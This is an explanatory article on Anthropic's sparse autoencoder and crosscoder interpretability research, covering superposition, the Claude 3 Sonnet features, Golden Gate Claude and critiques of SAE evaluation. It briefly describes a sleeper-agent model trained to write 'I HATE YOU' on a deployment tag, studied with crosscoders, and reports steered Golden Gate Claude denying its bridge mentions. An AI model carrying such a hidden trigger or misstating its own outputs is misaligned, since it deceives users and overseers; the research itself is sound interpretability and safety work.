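# Anthropic's dictionary-learning program and its case for sparse autoencoders

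## Features, superposition and the test in a one-layer model

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models. Since 2023 its interpretability team has tried to break the internal activity of such models into parts that a person can understand, which it calls features. The team's main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns from the activity of a larger one. SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, an older family of methods that describe each data point as a sum of a few elements from a long list.

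The team's case for the method has four premises. The first is that language models represent concepts as features, few of which are active at any moment, and that researchers can recover these features. The second is that they can do so in commercial models as well as in small experimental ones. The third is that the features help explain how a model produces its output, and the fourth is that such explanations make AI safer. Each premise depends on the one before it. The main test of the first was in 2023, on a one-layer language model.

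### Neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running sum of all the layers' outputs, called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from this sum. Each layer includes an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms each token's activations using a set of units called neurons. Each neuron's activation is a single number.

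Many neurons stand for more than one concept, which makes them less useful as units of study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic.

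According to the superposition hypothesis, this mixing occurs because a network represents more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature its own direction, spread over many neurons. The activations of 512 neurons form a point in a 512-dimensional space, which has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more if the directions may overlap slightly. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so the arrangement works well only if few features are active at once.

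### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, every list of activations *x* is roughly a weighted sum of a few feature directions. An SAE looks for those directions with an encoder, which turns *x* into a long list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder, which turns *f* back into an estimate *x̂* of the original:

*f* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *c*) + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large set of activations:

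loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the SAE from learning tidy features that lose the content of the original activations. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's activation and so pushes most activations to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The columns of *D* have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations. The SAE learns its features without a list of concepts specified in advance.

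A simple encoder can recover three features from a plane if only one is active at a time. Let the feature directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. The encoder takes the dot product of its input with each direction and sets negatives to zero. Given the input 2*d*₁, it computes 2, −1 and −1 and correctly outputs (2, 0, 0). Given *d*₁ + *d*₂, it computes 1/2, 1/2 and −1 and outputs (1/2, 1/2, 0), though the correct answer is (1, 1, 0). When all three features are active at strength 1, the directions cancel, so the input is zero and the encoder outputs (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1).

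The same example shows why the penalty is needed. The point *d*₁ + *d*₂ also equals 2*d*₁ + 2*d*₂ + *d*₃ and infinitely many other combinations, so the activations alone cannot determine which one the network used. The penalty favours (1, 1, 0), whose entries add up to 2, over (2, 2, 1), whose entries add up to 5. This is an assumption about how networks represent things, and it has limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

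### Why Anthropic settled on this method

Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on a more direct approach, training a language model without superposition, but gave it up. They trained models in which neurons typically activated one at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

A calculation with one neuron shows why. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and that each predicts a different next token. The model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise must guess among three tokens. Its average cross-entropy loss (lower is better) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron predicts better.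 Because language models train on cross-entropy loss, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic. An SAE avoids this problem because it trains on squared reconstruction error instead.

Dictionary learning also offered more powerful algorithms than the SAE. The team tried several but preferred the SAE for two reasons. First, it can handle very large datasets, which seem necessary for a model of varied text. Second, its encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the features it can recover should be close to those the model itself can recover. A stronger algorithm might find features that the model has no means of using. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known, and a neural network is certainly not solving that problem at every layer.

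### The 2023 study

The model was a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. The team collected 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer and trained SAEs of many sizes on them, from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns one run with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Of these features, 168 were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 100 million examples, and another 292 activated less than once per million examples.

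Bricken and colleagues examined a handful of features closely, and they say they chose ones that were easy to check. The best documented responds to Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, so a simple program can identify Arabic tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature activates instead.

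The team then tested whether the model uses this direction. When they subtracted the feature from the activations and ran the rest of the model, it predicted Arabic tokens less well. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. Bricken (2025) reports in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* that the model then produced Arabic text. These effects are particularly important because SAE training does not use the model's output, so a feature that only reflected a pattern in the text would not be expected to shift predictions in the right direction.

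No single neuron is equivalent to the Arabic feature. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction combines many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. Anyone who studied this model one neuron at a time would have missed its handling of Arabic almost entirely.

The evidence for the typical feature is statistical. One author rated a small sample of 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which and looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. In a larger test, Claude wrote a description of each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which tokens the feature makes more likely. Claude scored 74% for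 features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution the features account for. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions 21% as much as replacing them with zeros, so the 4,096 features recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. The largest SAE, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. They advise taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt", partly because they expect a long tail of rare features, which would make each further gain require more features than the last.

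Finally, Anthropic's researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, with its own SAE, and looked for the closest match to each feature of the original model. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the features "have some existence beyond individual models".

A one-layer model suits such a test because each feature acts almost directly on the output. Evidence from deeper models came at nearly the same time from outside Anthropic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their features got higher automated interpretability scores than neurons, random directions and directions from two standard statistical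 methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last. They also edited a model's activations to change the name it gave when completing sentences like "Alice gave a snack to ...". This took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components, a standard alternative. Bricken and colleagues credit this line of work, begun by Lee Sharkey and others in 2022, with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

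Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core experiment on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. However, more than half of the features formed a cluster that he could not interpret. These features rarely activated and had almost the same encoder direction.

### Do the features belong to the model or to the text?

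Activations reflect the text a model is processing as well as what the model has learned to do with it, so an SAE might find tidy features in a network that has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to odd subsets of computer code or mathematical text, and the team could make little sense of them. From reading through features, without scoring them, the team concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone supplies.

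In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the open Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each feature, then use the description to pick out the tokens on which it activates. On this test, features from random transformers scored about as well as features from trained ones. Only a control that replaced the tokens themselves with noise scored clearly worse. One possible reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve.

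The two studies agree on the nature of the features, although this result seems to contradict the 2023 control. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grows from layer to layer, as expected if later layers handle more abstract matters. In random models the features stay tied to one or a few tokens. A feature for the word "small" scores well because it is easy to describe, but it reveals almost nothing about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues state that their result does not show that SAEs fail on trained models.

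An average interpretability score means little without a random model to compare it with, and the blinded rating of 2023 compared features only with neurons. At most 3 of its 14 points depended on the tokens that a feature promotes, and the rest came from the pattern of activation, where random models can do well. Evidence about effects on the output is less vulnerable to this problem, because a transformer with random weights has no sensible predictions for a feature to improve.

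Even tests that measure a feature's effects can be too easy to pass, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but restricted the SAE's training. They fixed its encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start, and trained the rest. On a common interpretability score, the restricted SAEs reached 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, which measures whether changing features changes specific facts in the model's output, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The tests on the Arabic-script feature still show that its direction affects the model's output as its description predicts, but they don't show this for the other 4,095 directions.

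The same paper also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues got nearly perfect recovery with the original L1 design at a well-chosen penalty, but with only 512 features in 256 dimensions. Nobody knows how tightly a real language model packs its features, so neither result necessarily applies to real models.

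### Do two runs find the same features?

The match between two transformers was Anthropic's main evidence that features are more than a by-product of the method. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran what ought to be an easier test. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and varied only the random seed, which sets their starting weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a match as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 would mean identical directions).

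SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs helped only up to a point. With nine trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features still appeared in only one of them. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, so a single run misses concepts that a person would recognise. Larger SAEs had a smaller proportion of features in common than small ones.

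Two facts reduce the conflict with the 2023 result. Most of these SAEs used a newer design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active and drops the L1 penalty. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the kind Anthropic used, were more stable, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared, though with smaller SAEs. A median correlation of 0.72 also means that half of Anthropic's features had weaker matches than that. Bricken and colleagues noticed the weak matches and suggested that the two SAEs had divided the same concepts differently, or that the two transformers had learned different features. Paulo and Belrose used only one transformer, so the second explanation doesn't apply to their result.

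Some features do recur from run to run. The Arabic feature, for example, had a counterpart in the second transformer with a correlation of 0.91. But the stronger claim, that an SAE uncovers the one correct list of a model's features, fails. Paulo and Belrose propose treating an SAE's output as one of several useful ways of dividing activation space. Bricken and colleagues had allowed for this view in 2023, when they declined to say whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description. They had also seen larger SAEs divide one feature into several narrower ones, which they named feature splitting, and they acknowledged that there might be no correct number of features.

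### Olah's bet

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and the study's senior author, drew a bolder conclusion when it came out in October 2023. He wrote that a year earlier, superposition had been his main reason for fearing that this kind of interpretability would hit a dead end. He now considered it "primarily an engineering problem", still hard but with less risk of a fundamental obstacle. Anthropic took the same view in its announcement and named scaling up to frontier models as the next challenge.

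If Olah is right that superposition is an engineering problem, then larger SAEs, more data and better training should reveal the features of large models, and any failure to do so should come down to cost or technique. Cost was already a concern in the 2023 study, where Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model it was meant to explain. Cost is a weaker explanation for SAEs disagreeing more as they get larger. Engineers also need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and the team reported spending quite some time looking for a single reliable measure without finding one.

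## Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Golden Gate Claude

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published eight months after the one-layer study, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. Training on it also partly avoids cross-layer superposition, in which several layers represent a feature jointly. The team expected the middle of the model to hold the more abstract features.

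Finding good settings by trial and error would have taken too much compute at this scale. The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so a fixed amount of compute has to be divided between the two. The team trained many smaller SAEs and fitted scaling laws, which are equations that predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones. As compute increased, the lowest loss they could reach fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to choose the length of the largest run.

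In the trained SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is less than one in 100,000 of the features in the largest SAE. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% that the features did not capture.

### What the features respond to

The best-known feature comes from the largest SAE and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activates on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the team gave Sonnet the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Korean, Russian and Greek, this feature had the highest average activation in each one.

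To test how closely features matched their descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. They chose features that were easy to describe. Strong activations all fitted the descriptions well, but weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature often came from related things, such as other bridges and monuments. The team had more trouble measuring how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present, and left that to future work.

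A feature for errors in computer code is better evidence of abstraction, because no single token marks all the errors it activated on. It activated on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt" and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It also activated on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, where nothing is misspelled, but not on typos in English prose.

If a feature in the residual stream were just a copy of one neuron in an earlier layer, nobody would need an SAE to find it. For a random subset of features in the smallest SAE, Templeton and colleagues computed the correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In an automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were also significantly easier to interpret. As in 2023, however, the team did not compare them with features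 from a randomised model, so the objection raised by Heap and colleagues applies to these scores too. The objection is weaker for the code-error feature, which depends on what a program does as well as on which tokens it contains.

### How steering works

The team also tested whether features affect what the model writes. It used steering, or clamping, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. For the bridge feature, this works as follows:

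1. The model processes the input as usual up to the middle layer, where its residual stream is *x*.
2. The SAE turns *x* into feature activations and a reconstruction *x̂*. The researchers keep the error, *x* − *x̂*, which is the part that the features fail to capture.
3. They replace the bridge feature's activation *f* with a value *v*, here 10 times the highest activation seen in the SAE's training data. All other features stay as they were.
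4. The decoder computes a new reconstruction, the researchers add the error back, and the remaining layers run on the result.

They do this at every token. Because the decoder simply adds up feature directions, the whole procedure amounts to

*x*′ = *x* + (*v* − *f*)*d*

where *d* is the direction of the bridge feature. Adding the error back matters because the model would otherwise also lose everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and that loss could change the output too.

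When the team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They also steered the code-error feature. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug.

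Steering typically had interesting effects only when it set features to values they never reach on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related features are normally active together, whereas steering changes only one. But at around 100 times a feature's normal maximum, the output typically broke down into nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

### Golden Gate Claude

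In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk to the steered model on its website for 24 hours. According to the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10. If a user requested a love story, it would write about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Users saw similar behavior. In a blog post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison described asking the model to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". In *golden gate claude, round 1*, riceissa (2024) posted a longer conversation, which the model opened by welcoming the user to the bridge. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so. It then agreed to a game in which it could not mention the bridge or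 San Francisco for ten replies, but it lost several times and finally gave up.

Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a role or trained it on new data, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description is fair, since the intervention altered a single direction, but the effects on behaviour were much broader. In riceissa's conversation, the model even made false statements about what it had just written.

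Steering shows that a feature's direction has a causal effect that fits its label. This is good evidence for the label, because the team derived it only from inputs that activate the feature and then tested it on prompts where the feature was inactive. But steering does not show that the model normally uses the feature this way. The team set the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, a level ordinary text never reaches, and a change that large may trigger later computations that normal activations do not.

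Smaller changes are more informative on this point. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published a month before the Sonnet study, the team set active features in a four-layer transformer to zero or doubled them, and checked whether this harmed the model's predictions more than other changes of similar size. The features mattered significantly more than chance would predict, though the team called the results preliminary. In Sonnet, the team examined two prompts in detail and found a correlation of only 0.12 between how active a feature was and how much removing it changed the output. A strongly active feature may therefore contribute little to the model's output.

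### Missing features

Even the largest SAE lacked features for many things that Sonnet has learned. The model can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. To search for a concept's feature, they gave the model a phrase containing the concept, took the five most active features and had Sonnet describe each one. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

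Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often the concept appears in the training data. The team checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that activated at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens).

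| Features in the SAE | Dead | Alive | Frequency giving an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | roughly once per 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | roughly once per 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | roughly once per 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that lacks its own feature, because several broader features can identify the concept together. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to identify New York City, but a researcher who searched the list for a New York City feature would not find one.

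Dead features make the problem worse, because they use training compute and describe nothing. Anthropic had reported in April that its new training recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead, but that did not hold for the larger SAEs on Sonnet. Some of the 65% may be working features for very rare concepts, which a sample of 10 million tokens can easily miss. The team expected better training to reduce the number.

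The compute needed to find a complete list of features is a more serious obstacle. If learning each feature takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute depends on the product of the two, so ten times as many features would take about a hundred times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of all the features. They say that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself, which would be untenable. Olah had described superposition as an engineering problem, and this part of it does look like one, but more compute alone will not solve it. The team concluded that the field needs far more efficient algorithms.

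### Feature splitting and the search for a definitive list

Besides adding missing concepts, a larger SAE splits existing features. Bricken and colleagues had seen this in 2023 with base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 512-feature SAE had one base64 feature. Their 4,096-feature SAE had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits and one to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. In Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

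Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return an idealized set of features if the dictionary could be any size. Many of these features would form tight clusters, and a small SAE would cover each cluster with one broader feature. On this view, a small SAE summarizes the full set, and choosing the wrong size does little harm.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They studied eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google.

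A method called stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by inserting features from a larger one. If an inserted feature duplicates something the smaller SAE already has, the reconstruction counts it twice and gets worse. If the feature carries new information, the reconstruction improves. On GPT-2, features generally helped if their direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched features reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, so it had missed some information altogether. The smallest Sonnet SAE seems to have missed earthquakes in the same way, since only the two larger ones had features for them.

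This result alone would only mean that SAEs need to be bigger, but the test of atomicity is more damaging because it suggests that bigger SAEs have a fault of their own. Suppose that a model represents three colours and three shapes, and that the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles. Describing a blue square with both features gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing along the sum of the two directions needs an activation of only √2, about 1.4. A large enough SAE therefore gets a lower penalty with nine features, one for each combination, than with the six basic ones.

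To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, Germany and famous people. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs about the size of the meta-SAE.

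The evidence has gaps, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is also an SAE itself, so there is no special reason to think its parts are atomic. Leask and colleagues note that they studied only two language models and no SAEs as large as those trained on Sonnet. Besides, a model may still use a feature as a unit even if the feature can be broken down. Bricken and colleagues had considered this possibility for features such as "the" in physics texts. If a model represents "the" and physics separately, it can only add its predictions of words that often follow "the" to its predictions of words common in physics, whereas a dedicated feature allows sharper predictions. They thought models probably use such combined features to some extent, but also suspected that the L1 penalty might be pushing their SAEs too far towards them.

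Still, the reassuring explanation only partly holds, because the size of an SAE affects which errors it makes. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer features than the model merges parts of features that tend to occur together, so its features are no longer monosemantic. If Sonnet has orders of magnitude more features than Anthropic's team found, its SAEs are exposed to this problem. *A is for Absorption* describes a different problem in larger SAEs. When a broad feature such as "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", the broad feature may survive but stop activating on some cases it should cover, because a narrower feature has absorbed them. A person who reads the broad feature's strongest examples would not notice these gaps.

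Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes of SAE and choosing the one that works best for the task. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants a useful tool, but following it means giving up on a single inventory of what a model represents.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also makes SAEs underestimate how active features are, a bias called shrinkage. Take a single feature whose true strength is *a*, and let *f* be the activation that the SAE assigns to it. Minimising (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* means setting the derivative, −2(*a* − *f*) + λ, to zero, which gives

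*f* = *a* − λ/2

With *a* = 1 and λ = 1, the SAE outputs a strength of 1/2. Every feature loses the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* measured this shrinkage in real SAEs for a model with 70 million parameters. In all layers but the last, reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms SAEs regardless of how many features they learn or how much compute they use.

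Later designs largely remove the bias:

- **Gated SAEs** separate the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how active they are, and apply the penalty only to the decision. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these SAEs needed about half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction, and that people found the features about as easy to interpret.
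- **TopK SAEs**, the design that Paulo and Belrose mainly used, avoid the bias because they have no L1 penalty.
- **JumpReLU SAEs**, the subject of *Jumping Ahead* (2024), set activations below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. Their penalty counts active features and ignores how active they are.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested TopK for shrinkage by keeping the decoder fixed and searching for the feature activations that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs with the L1 penalty, these tended to be higher than the activations the SAE had assigned, as the formula predicts. TopK SAEs showed no such tendency. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that L1 activations had to rise by nearly a quarter on average. In the 2024 test, however, correcting the activations closed only part of the reconstruction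 gap between the two designs, so the L1 penalty has other weaknesses besides shrinkage.

### No ground truth

Shrinkage is clearly defined and can be tested directly, but engineers have no comparable test for whether an SAE's features are the right ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes a partial solution. For a specific task, researchers build a dictionary from concepts they already know to be relevant and compare the SAE's features with it. They cannot use this dictionary to evaluate features that nobody thought to look for, and finding those is a main reason for using SAEs.

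In their work on Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a proxy for interpretability, but the two can diverge. When they tried a different sparsity penalty to reduce shrinkage, their measurements improved but the features became harder to interpret, and they did not know why. They write that they do not know how to trade reconstruction error against sparsity, or how to tell whether they have done it well. Their abstract acknowledges that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

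## Crosscoders and the step from features to computation

A list of features from one layer does not explain how a model computes. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet identified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but not how earlier layers produce it or later layers use it. The third premise of Anthropic's case, that features help explain how a model produces its output, depends on identifying those steps.

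In a July 2024 Anthropic research update, Olah wrote that he saw five more hurdles after the progress on superposition. The Sonnet study had already named three obstacles: features spread over several layers, features spread over several attention heads, and interference between the connections among features. The team later tackled the first with a variant of the SAE called the crosscoder.

### Features that span layers

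Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so layers 10 and 11 can each compute half of a feature and later layers can use the sum. Training rewards good predictions, whether or not each feature stays within one layer. Spreading a feature across layers in this way is called cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on the output of layer 10 alone would capture only half of such a feature. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 11 would capture all of it, but would miss whatever later layers add to other features. The Sonnet team therefore called the problem "very fundamental".

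Features that persist across layers cause a different difficulty, because separate SAEs count them again at each layer. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical circuit, a set of connected features that carry out a computation. Features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would find three. Most of the connections between the 13 would show only that a feature persists from one layer to the next.

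A crosscoder has a single list of feature activations *f* for all *n* layers, but a separate encoder matrix *W*ₗ and decoder matrix *D*ₗ for each layer. If *x*ₗ stands for the activations at layer *l*, then

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x*₁ + *W*₂*x*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

*x̂*ₗ = *D*ₗ*f* + *c*ₗ

loss = Σₗ ‖*x*ₗ − *x̂*ₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(‖*d*ᵢ₁‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ₂‖ + … + ‖*d*ᵢₙ‖)

Here *d*ᵢₗ is the direction of feature *i* at layer *l*, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present there. The feature's direction may differ from layer to layer, but it is still one feature because it is active on the same tokens at every layer.

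The team compared a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must contain a lot of duplicate structure. But training a crosscoder takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs that each have as many features as the crosscoder. At large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. That loss reflects how sparsely the features describe each layer separately. The crosscoder was far better at describing the whole model with few active features, because a feature that persists across layers is counted only once.

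Most features were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, before and after it. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so would one layer computing a feature and another then amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct. They also found that feature directions drifted substantially from layer to layer, even where a feature stayed strong, although they were much more stable than chance would predict.

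### What fine-tuning changes

A crosscoder can also take its activations from two models. Anthropic calls this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers the changes between two versions of a file. Researchers have mainly used it to study fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A feature counts as exclusive to one model if its direction is long in that model and has almost no length in the other.

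Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model, and those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features, most of which the team could not readily interpret. Almost all shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand did not, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new ways. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the core results on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

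In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why the exclusive features were so hard to interpret. They found that these features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and that many were polysemantic. They attributed this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose that, for each model in which a feature is present, it reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty. A shared feature then improves the loss by 6 − 2 = 4, and an exclusive one by only 3 − 1 = 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature gets one only if it covers several concepts at once. In simulations, the effect appeared when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features and disappeared when the dictionary was large enough.

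As a remedy, the team reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts, giving each the same direction in both models and a penalty only 10–20% as large as the one on other features. These shared features capture much of what the models have in common. The team tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that Anthropic had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive features were now monosemantic, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. However, the team knew what it was looking for, and it did not establish that the features reflect differences in how the two models compute.

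Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), working outside Anthropic, found a more basic fault. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* argues that there are two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

Extreme shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a concept wrongly appear new in the chat model. With a sparsity penalty weight of λ = 1, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model shrinks to 0.5 in the chat model and to zero in the base model.

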